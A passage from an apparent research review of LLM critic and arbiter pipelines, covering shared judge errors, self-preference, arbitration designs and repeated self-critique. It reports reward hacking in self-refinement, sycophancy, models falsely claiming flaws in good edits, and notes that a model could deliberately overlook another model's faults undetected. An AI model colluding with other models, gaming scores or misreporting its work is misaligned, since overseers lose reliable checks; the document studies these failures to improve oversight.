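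Rao and Callison-Burch selected 84 errors that Jev had made with high confidence on graded scales. The language models repeated Jev's wrong rating in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0 per cent. Judges that share a tendency to be too strict would often match by chance, so the researchers also checked how often each language model gave the same wrong rating to other texts with the same criterion and human rating. From this they calculated an expected match rate of 50.3 per cent. For the Decider's confident errors, the observed rate was 86.5 per cent and the expected rate 47.9 per cent. More reasoning and more expensive models from the same vendors made little difference to the result for Jev's errors.

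The 96 per cent figure is an extreme case because it covers only confident errors. Across all of Jev's errors on graded scales, the repeat rate exceeded the expected rate by 9 to 34 points, depending on the set of texts. Some of the errors are also debatable. Of the 84 confident errors, 72 were on texts that several people had rated, and the raters disagreed on 62 of these. The raters worked from their own instructions, so the models may share an interpretation of the criteria that not all the raters held.

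Shared errors limited how much accuracy improved when the two kinds of judge were combined. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which a decision model kept its confident verdicts and passed the rest to one of the three language models. Even with the most favourable confidence threshold, the system was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, although it often cost much less. Shared errors also limit an arbiter that sees only a critic's flags.

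### The precedent from software

Software engineers found a similar problem with human programmers, whose independently written programs can fail on the same inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested 27 versions of one program, prepared independently from the same specification. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions came from two universities and were extremely reliable individually, but that two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. Each version went through a million tests, and the analysis rejected independence of failures at the 99 per cent level.

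Knight and Leveson's experiment drew heavy criticism from supporters of N-version programming. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they stress that they examined only one aspect of the method, whether versions fail independently. They also limited their conclusion to "the particular problem that was programmed", as quoted on Ganssle's blog about embedded systems. The result undermines reliability estimates that multiply failure rates, but it does not show that a second version is useless. Similarly, correlated errors between two models do not show that the second model is useless.

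Language models have more obvious reasons to make the same errors than those programmers did, because developers train them on overlapping text and sometimes on other models' output.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output, or output like it, above its merit. It differs from a shared blind spot, which makes a critic miss the same fault in anybody's text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose between two summaries of a news article, one of them their own. All three favoured their own summaries. GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from others with 73.5 per cent accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better, their self-preference grew as their recognition improved.

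A model that writes better summaries than other models should prefer its own. To account for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts an outside judgment of an answer's quality from the score the model gives its own answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses tasks with checkable answers and finds that stronger models prefer their own answers more often, largely because those answers are more often right.

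Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, identify another confusion. A judge that got a question wrong may later choose its own wrong answer over a right one simply because it cannot tell which is right. To test for this, they swapped the judge's wrong answer for another model's wrong answer to the same question:

excess = P(judge chooses its own wrong answer) − P(judge chooses another model's wrong answer)

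They conclude that only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference exceeded this control, but the models differed widely. On a set of exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5 per cent, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0 per cent, 19.3 points more than it gave other models'. On news summaries like those in the 2024 study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured their own inferior summaries less than other models' inferior ones. That comparison used between 59 and 173 summaries per case and used GPT-5 to decide which were inferior.

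This finding is still a concern for anyone building a pipeline, because a critic that accepts a wrong answer whoever wrote it will let the error through even when the author's name is hidden. Most of what earlier studies called self-preference may be different models failing to detect the same errors.

Models can still favor their own answers when the criteria are clear. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models judge whether answers met criteria that a program can check. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it passed failed criteria in its own answers by its average rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On programming tasks, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20.15 for GPT-5, though two of the twelve models had ratios below 1, within the range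 of chance. On IFEval's simpler instructions, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but most were too close to 1 to rule out chance.

GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, but it was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97 per cent of its verdicts correct. It passed other models' failures so rarely that even a modest error rate on its own code would produce a large ratio. The ratio also compares different kinds of failure, because GPT-5's own mistakes are by definition on problems it found hard, while weaker models also fail easy ones. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but the ratio of 20 is not adjusted for it. A vote among judges from five families reduced self-preference on IFEval without eliminating it.

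Two more studies differ on whether judges favor their own output. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference among ten judges after adjusting for quality. Much of the apparent effect came from two judges that gave inflated scores and barely distinguished good work from bad. But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges ranked it.

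That preference did not weaken when the researchers removed the rubric, but shrank slightly when they revealed who wrote each answer. This suggests that recognising the author is not the main cause. A model may produce the kind of answer it scores highly, and anonymising the drafts would not prevent this.

### What the measurements leave out

Most of these studies compare models that answer questions or judge finished work. None measures how often a critic catches the errors in an actor's draft and helps correct them. Reading the draft could make the critic's errors more like the actor's, because a confident wrong argument can mislead a model that would have solved the problem alone. It could also make their errors less alike, because a calculation mistake is often easier to spot than to avoid. A φ measured on exam questions is therefore only a rough guide to how often a critic will catch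 an actor's errors.

The studies also concern unintentional errors. A model that deliberately overlooked another model's faults could still have a low error correlation (φ) with it on ordinary questions, where it had no reason to help. A low φ is therefore no evidence that two models wouldn't deliberately help each other.

### Whether another vendor's model is enough

Using models from different vendors avoids the most direct form of self-preference but does not ensure that their errors are independent. In Hossain and colleagues' test, frontier judges from different vendors had an average correlation of 0.42, and three of Google's Gemini models averaged 0.40. Their prediction that judges from the same family would share more errors held on one dataset but not on another.

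Models from different companies may still be very similar. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Perplexity built the Decider on a Qwen model, and the Decider's training code uses an OpenAI model to label some of the examples. The Decider would therefore be a less independent check on an OpenAI model's work than a designer might expect from the names.

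Lu and colleagues found that verifiers from other families gave the largest gains, so changing families is still a sensible default. But the correlations suggest that the gain will be smaller when both models are near the frontier, so designers should measure it for their particular pair.

Hossain and colleagues found much lower correlations, averaging 0.07, between frontier models and small open ones. But a small model's lower accuracy can lead to many more false alarms. If an actor chooses the right response on 920 of 1,000 items, an equally accurate critic from another vendor, with a correlation of 0.56, would object to about 32 of the 80 wrong choices and 32 of the 920 right ones. A small model that is right 66 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.07, would object to about 44 of the wrong choices and 304 of the right ones. It would catch twelve more errors but raise almost seven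 false alarms for every valid objection, so its value would depend on how well the arbiter could tell valid objections from false alarms.

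## Experiments on the arbiter

An arbiter can select one of several answers, rule on a critic's flags, or write a new answer from the drafts and comments it receives. An arbiter that selects cannot return the right answer if no candidate contains it. One that rules on flags can rule wrongly, and it never considers a fault that the critic missed. One that writes a new answer can repair a fault that the critic did not flag, but it can also copy an error from a bad draft into a good one.

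### TriAdReview and its 212 disputes

TriAdReview, by Zhou and colleagues, comes closest to the full actor-critic-arbiter pattern. The actor, DeepSeek v4 Pro, writes a technical document, and two critics review it separately. One, agnes-2.0-flash, challenges the design and looks for needless complexity. The other, mimo-v2.5-pro, looks for security gaps and ways the system could crash or lose data. Each flag a critic raises contains a severity, a proposed change and a reason the design will fail without it, but no quotation from the document. When the actor rejects a flag, a judge rules for the critic, the actor or a compromise, such as keeping a feature but adding a security audit.

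Zhou and colleagues ran five tasks five times in each of three configurations, 75 runs in all. A model scored every document from 1 to 10 on completeness, technical depth, feasibility, novelty and clarity.

| Configuration | Critics | Handling of flags | Rounds | Mean score (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor alone | 0 | None | 0 | 23.8 |
| One critic | 1 | Actor adopts all | 1 | 24.7 |
| Full system | 2 | Arbiter rules on disputes | 2 | 26.2 |

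The full system scored 10.1 per cent higher than the actor alone and cost about seven times as much per run ($0.117 against $0.017). The experiment does not show how much the arbiter contributed, because the full system also has a second critic and a second round. To find out, Zhou and colleagues would have had to keep both critics and both rounds and change only who settles the disputes.

The judges ruled on 212 disputes. They sided with the actor in 123 (58.0 per cent) and with the critic in 32 (15.1 per cent), and they imposed a compromise in 57 (26.9 per cent). Nobody checked these rulings against an independent standard, so the actor may have won most disputes because the critics raised many invalid flags or because the judges dismissed many valid ones.

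Another problem is that the rotation of judges lets DeepSeek judge its own case, although Zhou and colleagues claim that it prevents any model from doing so. Their stated rules have mimo judge disputes over agnes's flags and DeepSeek judge disputes over mimo's. Since DeepSeek is also the actor, it rules on objections to its own document that it has already rejected. Another rule has agnes judge DeepSeek's rejected suggestions, although DeepSeek makes none in this system. Having agnes judge mimo's flags would fix the fault. The paper does not break down the verdicts by judge, so an unknown share of the 58 per cent may come from DeepSeek ruling in its own favour.

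A model that judges challenges to its own answers can also give in too easily. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, in this role. When the challenger was right and the model wrong, the models ended with the right answer 84.1 and 93.2 per cent of the time. But they also gave up right answers so readily that the paper calls their behaviour close to unconditional surrender.

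TriAdReview's scores are also weak evidence. The main scorer was DeepSeek v4 Pro, the same model as the actor. That model wrote the documents in all three configurations, so a simple preference for its own style would not explain the gain. The greater risk is that it misses the same faults when scoring as when writing. The second scorer, mimo, was also one of the critics, so it might be expected to score documents higher when they had been revised in response to its criticisms. Yet it scored the full system only 2.7 per cent higher than the actor alone (30.2 against 29.4), a difference that was not statistically significant. In the main scorer's results, novelty accounts for 1.1 of the 2.4 points gained and completeness for only 0.1.

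The results also varied between tasks. Scores rose by 27.6 per cent on a security audit, 20.8 per cent on code generation and 15.6 per cent on architecture design, but fell by 0.8 per cent on reviewing a proposal and 7.5 per cent on requirements analysis. The overall gain is statistically significant (p < 0.05) if each run is counted separately, but when each task counts once, chance alone would produce an average change this large about one time in six, so the gain may not carry over to other tasks.

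Requirements analysis did worse because the critics' suggestions led to the removal of parts that the task required. One suggestion was to cut a module for real-time sentiment analysis. Cuts that the actor accepted were never passed to the arbiter. The documents shrank by an average of 17 per cent, and their completeness score fell from 4.4 to 2.8. The critics also received only the first 3,000 characters of each document, roughly 500 words, so they had no information about the rest. Zhou and colleagues rewrote agnes's prompt to make it look for missing requirements and say that this narrowed the gap. However, they give the shortfall after the rewrite as 7.5 per cent, the same as in their main results, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

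### A meta-reviewer compared with debate and voting

MARS, which came second to Adversarial Review on Qiu and Gill's programming tasks, gives its arbiter more to do. In *MARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an author writes out its reasoning and an answer, and reviewers assess them without seeing each other's comments. Each reviewer accepts or rejects the answer, states its confidence and gives reasons. A meta-reviewer then reads the answer and all the reviews. It either accepts the answer or sends the author a single set of reasons and suggestions, so the author doesn't have to reconcile conflicting comments.

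In one example, the author had to calculate a dog's weight. It correctly found that the dog weighed 22 times as much as a second dog, whose weight the question gave as 10 pounds. But it then recalculated the second dog's weight as 5/11 of a pound. One reviewer identified this mistake, while the other said only that the calculations were wrong. The meta-reviewer passed on the specific objection, and the author reached the right answer of 220 pounds.

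Models tend to overstate their confidence, so MARS also calculates a confidence score from the probabilities that the reviewer assigned to its own words. For a review of N tokens t₁ to t_N, the score is

confidence = exp( (1/N) × Σ log P(tₖ) )

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It measures how predictable the wording was to the reviewer, which is only loosely related to whether the objection is right. A reviewer that confidently repeats a common misconception could get a high score.

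Wang and colleagues tested MARS on graduate-level science (GPQA), general academic questions (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K). These are the averages over their five models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 and are all old by current standards:

| Method | GPQA | MMLU | GSM8K | Tokens per GPQA question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 39.4% | 73.8% | 82.5% | 707 |
| Self-critique | 39.3% | 74.4% | 79.3% | 1,554 |
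| Majority vote | 41.7% | 74.9% | 85.1% | 2,788 |
| Debate | 44.2% | 75.7% | 85.9% | 14,010 |
| MARS | 45.2% | 76.4% | 86.1% | 6,027 |

MARS was about as accurate as debate and used fewer than half as many tokens on GPQA. In a debate, every model reads the others' answers, so token use rises steeply as models are added. In MARS, an extra reviewer adds one review for the meta-reviewer to read.

The comparison with voting is less clear. MARS beat the majority vote in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and test, by an average of two percentage points, but it used about twice as many tokens. Judging by the token counts, the vote used about four answers and could have used eight or nine with as many tokens as MARS. Each result also comes from three runs of 100 questions, so a difference of two points in any one combination could easily be due to chance.

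An invented example shows what an arbiter must do to beat a majority vote. Three models answer 100 questions. All three are right on 60, two are right on 15, one is right on 10 and none is right on 15. Whenever two models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer. A majority vote gets 75 questions right. A perfect selector would get 85, because it would also choose the right answer on the 10 questions that only one model got right. A selector that chooses correctly on only half of the 25 questions on which the models disagree would get 72 or 73, fewer than the vote. To beat the vote, it has to be right on more than 60 per cent of those 25, which are probably harder than average. A synthesiser could in principle exceed 85 by working out answers that no model gave, but it could also get some of the 60 questions wrong that all three models got right.

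Wang and colleagues also changed the arbiter while keeping the author and reviewers the same. This isolates the arbiter's effect in a way that TriAdReview's experiment does not. They used GPT-3.5 and the stronger Mixtral 8x22B on GPQA:

| Author | Reviewers | GPT-3.5 as arbiter | Mixtral as arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | One of each | 35.33% | 38.00% |
| GPT-3.5 | Two Mixtral | 36.00% | 39.00% |
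| Mixtral | One of each | 42.23% | 43.50% |
| Mixtral | Two GPT-3.5 | 46.40% | 41.67% |

The stronger arbiter did better in three of the four rows, but the arbiter that was a different model from the author also did better in three. The experiment therefore cannot show whether strength or independence matters more, and with samples of this size all four differences could be due to chance. The author's ability mattered more than either, since the worst result with Mixtral as author was better than the best with GPT-3.5 as author.

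Another variation shows how an arbiter can let bad criticism through. Wang and colleagues gave the reviewers contrasting personas, such as conservative and aggressive, and accuracy fell in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and test. Aggressive reviewers found fault with right answers, which could mislead the meta-reviewer into ordering needless changes. Wang and colleagues prompted the author to keep its answer if it disagreed with the meta-reviewer, but they acknowledge that this does not reliably prevent the problem.

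### Synthesis from many drafts

In Mixture-of-Agents, an influential design, the arbiter writes the answer. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; not the MARS team) arranges models in layers. Each model reads all the answers from the previous layer and writes a new one. Using only open models, the system scored 65.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5 per cent for GPT-4 Omni. In this benchmark, a GPT-4-based judge compares each answer with a reference answer, so the score measures the judge's preferences more than correctness.

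*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the gain comes from different models contributing different strengths by replacing the mixture with repeated samples from the best model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a synthesis of answers from six different models scored 59.1 per cent. A synthesis of six answers from WizardLM-2-8x22B, the best of the six, scored 65.7 per cent with the same synthesiser. Both syntheses improved on a single WizardLM answer, which scored 53.1 per cent. The other five models scored between 25.4 and 43.9 per cent alone and lowered the quality of the mixed drafts.

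Li and colleagues then used three small models, each the strongest of the three at one task. The tasks were MMLU, CRUX (predicting the inputs or outputs of short programs) and MATH (competition mathematics). Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, wrote every synthesis in this table:

| Method | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from the best model for the task | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
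| Best result among 13 mixtures | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Synthesis of six answers from the best model | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |

Synthesis did not always help. On CRUX and MATH, all 13 mixtures did worse than a single answer from the best model. On MATH, synthesis slightly worsened even six drafts from the mathematics model, probably because the synthesiser was much weaker at mathematics, scoring only 53.8 per cent alone. When the mathematics model synthesised three drafts itself, it scored 69.8 per cent, about the same as one of its answers. A synthesiser weaker than the actor can therefore erase the advantage of good drafts.

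Li and colleagues found that both quality and diversity helped, but that quality mattered more. They also built a combined test to suit mixtures, in which each model was best at one part. Only two mixtures beat resampling on this test, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. However, resampling requires knowing which model is best for the task, which a designer may not know for a new kind of task.

This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that verifiers from other families help most. A weak draft becomes part of the synthesis input, but a weak critic's flag has no effect if the arbiter dismisses it. The case for using different models is therefore stronger for critics than for actors. These scores also do not show whether synthesis beats selection, which would require comparing the two on the same drafts.

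### What advocates and juries cost

Some designs put more models around the arbiter. *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) describes a system that chooses the better of two answers. Advocates argue for each answer, and a judge scores the arguments. Five jurors with personas, such as a retired professor of ethics, then read an anonymised transcript and vote. One version has three advocates per answer and a single round, while the other has one advocate per answer and several rounds in which the advocates respond to each other.

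GPT-4-Turbo played every role in the main tests. This is how often each method agreed with human judgments on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens | Cost per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5% | 850 | $0.09 |
| D3, one round | 85.1% | 3,050 | $0.31 |
| D3, several rounds | 86.3% | 4,650 | $0.47 |

Across 100 comparisons, the one-round version costs $22 more than a single judge and gets about 12.6 more verdicts right, or roughly $1.75 per additional correct verdict. Going from one round to several costs another $16 for 1.2 more correct verdicts, or about $13 each.

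The advocates probably did not produce the gain. One juror without a persona scored 72.5 per cent, the same as a single judge without debate. Either the arguments did not help that juror, or Harrasse and colleagues reused the baseline figure for the one-juror result. Five jurors without personas reached 81.3 per cent, and adding personas raised this to 85.1 per cent, so most of the gain appears to come from having several jurors.

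That benefit is surprisingly large for five copies of one model. If five jurors were each right 72.5 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 87 per cent of the time, not much above the 81.3 per cent without personas. Kohli's more varied panel gained almost nothing from voting. The D3 paper's figures are also hard to reconcile, because the one-round version scores 80.6 per cent on objective tasks and 80.9 per cent on subjective ones, yet 85.1 per cent overall. The costs are a useful guide, but the accuracy gains need an independent test.

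Advocates may also make the arbiter's job harder. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that debate gives models an incentive to persuade the judge, which is not always the same as telling the truth. A critic asked only to list faults has less reason to argue for a flag it cannot support, unless its instructions or training reward it for winning.

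It is hard to separate the effect of good arguments from that of good rhetoric. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 argue legal cases before four judge models. In all eight pairings of advocate and judge, the advocate won more often when it was given the arguments from the original case, but the differences were small and only one was statistically significant. The judges therefore seem to respond to the content of arguments, at least a little. Advocates that were not given the original arguments could have thought of many of them on their own, so the small differences do not mean that rhetoric decided the rest.

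### Hiding who wrote what

*Durable Evaluation Framework* (Ryan, 2026) uses blind arbitration to try to prevent sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with someone whether or not they are right. Prompts give two models opposing standards for evaluating a claim, and each model argues once, independently. The system removes the two models' identities before a third model weighs the arguments and writes a synthesis.

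A single model answered 18.5 per cent of 200 SycophancyEval questions correctly. A baseline in which Ryan instructed a model to take the opposing side reached 29.0 per cent, and DeWin, a variant of blind arbitration, reached 48.5 per cent. Ryan reports one test statistic, z = 6.36, for DeWin's comparison with both baselines, but that value fits only the comparison with the single model. Against the stronger baseline, z is about 4.0, so chance is still an unlikely explanation.

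The cause of the gain is less certain, because these scores compare whole systems and do not separate the effect of hiding identities from the effects of the opposing standards or the third model. Another variant, BurGal, scored 53.0 per cent, but Ryan treats it only as a check on the architecture. BurGal sets a defender of the consensus against a dissenter, and the design favours the dissenter on every question in the test. A system that always resisted the suggested answer could do well on such questions without judging arguments any better. Adding questions where the suggested answer is right would expose such a system.

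Experiments on debate measure the effect of identity labels more directly. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, look at cases where a model and its peer have given different answers. They call the probability that the model switches to the peer's answer conformity, and the probability that it keeps its own answer obstinacy. In their theory, the gap between the two has two parts:

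conformity − obstinacy = [(belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer) + (weight on peer − weight on self)] / total belief

The first part of the gap depends on the answers, and the second depends only on who gave them. When the peer is a copy of the same model, the first part should average zero, because neither copy has better answers overall. Any remaining gap comes from the labels that mark an answer as the model's own or a peer's. Qwen-32B had a gap of 0.608 on MMLU, meaning that it switched to the peer's answer far more often than it kept its own. When Choi and colleagues removed the labels, the gap fell to 0.024. These models were debaters, not arbiters, and a model that treats two answers equally may still choose the wrong one.

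Removing model names from one place may not be enough. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) studied a system in which three models score political statements and may revise their scores after seeing one another's. The scorers saw model names in both a fact-checker's report and the other models' scores. Hiding the names in both places revealed identity bias effects that had cancelled each other out. Hiding them only in the scores made almost no difference, so a test that stopped there could have missed the bias. The study used only 30 statements, and a fixed formula settled the final scores, so it does not measure how a model would behave as the arbiter. Designers can still check every message that an arbiter receives for model names.

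A blind verdict also has little value if another model can overrule it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to judge disputes between the user and another person, then showed each model the verdict of a copy that did not know which side was the user's. A Qwen model followed the blind verdict in 85 per cent of cases and a GPT model in 79 per cent. The models departed from it often enough that significant sycophancy remained, and the paper concludes that the bias is partly intentional.

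An arbiter can see both sides at once, which gives it an advantage over an actor that faces a challenge alone. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models were more likely to accept a wrong counterargument when it came as a user's follow-up than when they compared both positions together. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) tested models under pressure from several peers that argued for the same wrong answer. Adding one dissenting peer with a correct argument reduced the rate at which models yielded by 54 to 73 percentage points. An actor's well-argued reply to an invalid flag could help an arbiter in the same way.

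### Order, length and confident tone

Even a blind arbiter can be influenced by how a case is presented. Earlier judge models often favoured the answer they read first. In the D3 experiments, reversing the order of the two answers changed a single GPT-4-Turbo juror's verdict in 18.3 per cent of comparisons. With five jurors and personas, it changed the verdict in 5.2 per cent.

This bias is now much weaker in recent language models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found an order effect of at most 6 in language model judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 in older ones. However, eight of the decision models tested still showed an order bias, and even Jev, one of the least affected, scored 8. Replacing a language model arbiter with a cheaper decision model could therefore bring the bias back. A designer can test for it by presenting each dispute in both orders, and can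 treat the dispute as unresolved if the verdict changes.

Older judges tended to prefer longer answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. All five of the 2026 language model judges penalised padding, sometimes enough to turn a verdict against the better answer. An actor could now lose a dispute over a sound decision because it defended the decision at great length. Giving the flag and the reply the same word limit would reduce this risk.

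The tone of the text still matters. *BiasScope* (2026) describes authority bias as undue trust in famous names, citations or phrases such as "studies show", and sentiment bias as a preference for positive or negative language. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that neither bias was weaker in the 2026 judges than in older ones. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites earlier work in which models gave way to confident challengers. *Challenging the Evaluator* found that detailed reasoning made a wrong rebuttal more persuasive, although casually worded feedback swayed models more than formal criticism did.

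An actor's reasons for rejecting a flag will usually sound technical, whether or not they are correct. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent* (2026), models sometimes rejected changes to their work that were known to be good. In 97 per cent of those cases they claimed to have found a flaw in the change, and they rarely said they preferred their own version. An arbiter that reads only the actor's reply could easily accept such a claim, so it needs the source or a test result to check the claim against.

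A panel of arbiters may not solve the problem, because the same wording can mislead all of them. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, differences between items, rather than between judges, accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in whether a change of sentiment reversed a language model's verdict. Some rewrites reversed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none.

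## Experiments on repeated rounds and on critiques of critiques

A designer who does not trust the output of one round can repeat the round, so that the critic examines the revised answer and the actor revises it again. The designer can also add a level, so that a second critic examines the first critic's objections. Researchers call both methods recursion, but the two fix different faults. In the library example, another round would have given the critic a second chance to notice the missing signature. Another level could have revealed that the flag about the £3 charge quoted only half a sentence, but it could not have found the missing signature unless the second critic also read the answer.

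### Ten rounds of self-critique

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, through up to ten rounds of self-critique. The models translated sentences into English from Yoruba and three other languages with little training data, wrote texts that had to include about 30 given words, and solved competition mathematics problems. In each round the model criticised its latest output and rewrote it. The pipeline kept the rewrite only if the model scored it higher than the previous version.

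Xu and colleagues measured how much the models overrated their own work:

bias = average of (model's own score − true score)

A perfect translation scores 0. Each minor error costs 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. For most of the true scores, they used an automatic measure that compares a translation with a reference translation. As a check, a graduate student rated 50 of each model's Yoruba translations from before the first revision and after the tenth:

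| Model | Bias before revision | Bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The bias grew because the models' own scores rose while the translations did not measurably improve. In one example, GPT-4 translated a sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic as one about four rats that had developed diabetes. Two rounds of revision changed the wording but left the mistake in place. The human rating was −11 both before and after the revisions, while GPT-4's own rating rose from −11 to a perfect 0.

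The rule for keeping rewrites may explain part of this growth, because selecting by a noisy score turns random scoring error into systematic overrating. If a model writes eleven equally good versions and its scores contain only normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest score will be about 6 points too high on average. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect without any rewriting. When Llama 2-7B translated each sentence several times and chose the version it rated best, its bias rose from 8.75 with one translation to 20.9 with 32. Scoring the final version again in a separate call would remove the part of the bias caused by selection, but not a preference built into the model's weights.

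Repetition did improve some outputs in a task where the errors were missing words, which are much easier to find than mistranslations. The share of GPT-3.5's texts that included every required word rose from about 2 per cent to about 20 per cent by the fifth round, although the model's own estimate rose faster.

Larger models were less prone to the growing bias, which levelled off after the fifth round in Llama 2-70B but kept growing in the 7B and 13B versions. Outside feedback helped more. Xu and colleagues replaced the self-critique with reports from InstructScore, a separate model that compares a translation with the reference and lists the location, type and severity of each error without supplying the correction. Translation quality then improved over five rounds. In the example about the mice, the human rating rose from −11 to −1 in two rounds, so GPT-4 could translate the sentence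 once the errors were pointed out. A real pipeline would seldom have a reference translation, so this result shows how well the actor can respond to accurate error reports, not how well an ordinary critic would perform.

### Essays marked by a model and by people

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested the same problem on writing, where there is no reference answer. Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. The experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. One model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, played both author and critic for five rounds. The critic gave comments and marks out of 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, plus an overall mark.

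The researchers also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to mark the essays against the same criteria. Three people marked each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same run. With GPT-3.5, the critic's overall marks started close to the human ones and then rose well above them, while the human marks fell in the last round. Only the human marks for grammar and punctuation kept rising with the critic's. GPT-4 also gave inflated marks, but the human markers saw improvement in its later essays.

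Pan and colleagues then had the same model mark each essay without seeing the conversation that had produced it. With GPT-3.5, these marks stayed close to the human ones. The researchers also varied how many earlier versions the author and the critic could see. The critic's marks clearly diverged from the human marks when both roles saw the same number of earlier versions, and the gap was larger with three versions than with one. When one role saw three and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant.

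They suggest that the author and critic exploit the same misreadings of the criteria because they are the same model. This explanation does not fit the isolated marks well, since a critic with the same weights should misread the criteria in the same way with or without the conversation. The critic may instead have been rewarding the author for following its advice, but then a critic that saw more history than the author should also have inflated its marks. With 23 essays in each setting, the lack of a gap could also be due to chance.

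Whatever the cause, a designer can easily remedy it by taking the final score from a fresh call given only the finished text. A single score is still unreliable. In a sample run that Pan and colleagues published, the author returned an essay unchanged, and the critic lowered its mark for detail from 9 to 7.

### Repetition with newer models

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of newer models. It tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and GPT-4.1 judged which ones an answer met. In one condition, the model revised its answer for up to five turns without being told what was wrong, and could stop when it judged its answer good enough. In the other, it was told which criteria it had failed.

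Without guidance, the scores changed little. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points, Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.8 and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. There was plenty of room for improvement, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 31.3 per cent and GPT-5 scored 29.1. With guidance, Claude Opus 4.1 rose by 79.7 points to 98.4 per cent, while Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, gained only 28.7 points. In the terms of the earlier arithmetic, the strong models had a high repair rate and a very low catch rate.

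The contrast exaggerates the value of a good critic, because the flags came from the same checklist that determined the score. Some of the faults may have been missing points that an examiner wanted but a sensible writer could leave out. Claude Sonnet 4 did improve its own work on competition mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the flat scores may not apply to current ones.

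*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) partly contradicts the older findings on reasoning. It counts how often each further revision corrects or spoils an answer, and reports that revisions kept correcting wrong answers and spoiled few right ones. The models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and an explicit self-critique step helped the weaker ones most. The revised answers also stayed varied across parallel runs.

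The number of useful rounds depends on the quality of the first draft. In *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026), two models write equations for how a material deforms, and the pipeline tests the equations against laboratory measurements. For rubber, results varied too much between runs to show any trend over the rounds. For brain tissue, the first revision helped a little and the second did not. For skin, the most difficult material, accuracy rose in every round. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) found a similar pattern when a model repeatedly rewrote the instructions used to train other models, with most of the benefit coming in the early rounds.

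Even when accuracy improves, a model's confidence can become less reliable. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared plain Llama with a reasoning model based on it over several rounds of self-improvement. The reasoning model's accuracy kept improving, while plain Llama's eventually declined. The paper concludes that repeated self-improvement can introduce or increase bias in a model's confidence estimates. A pipeline that stops once confidence passes a threshold would then tend to stop too early.

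### Whether exchanging answers moves a group towards the truth

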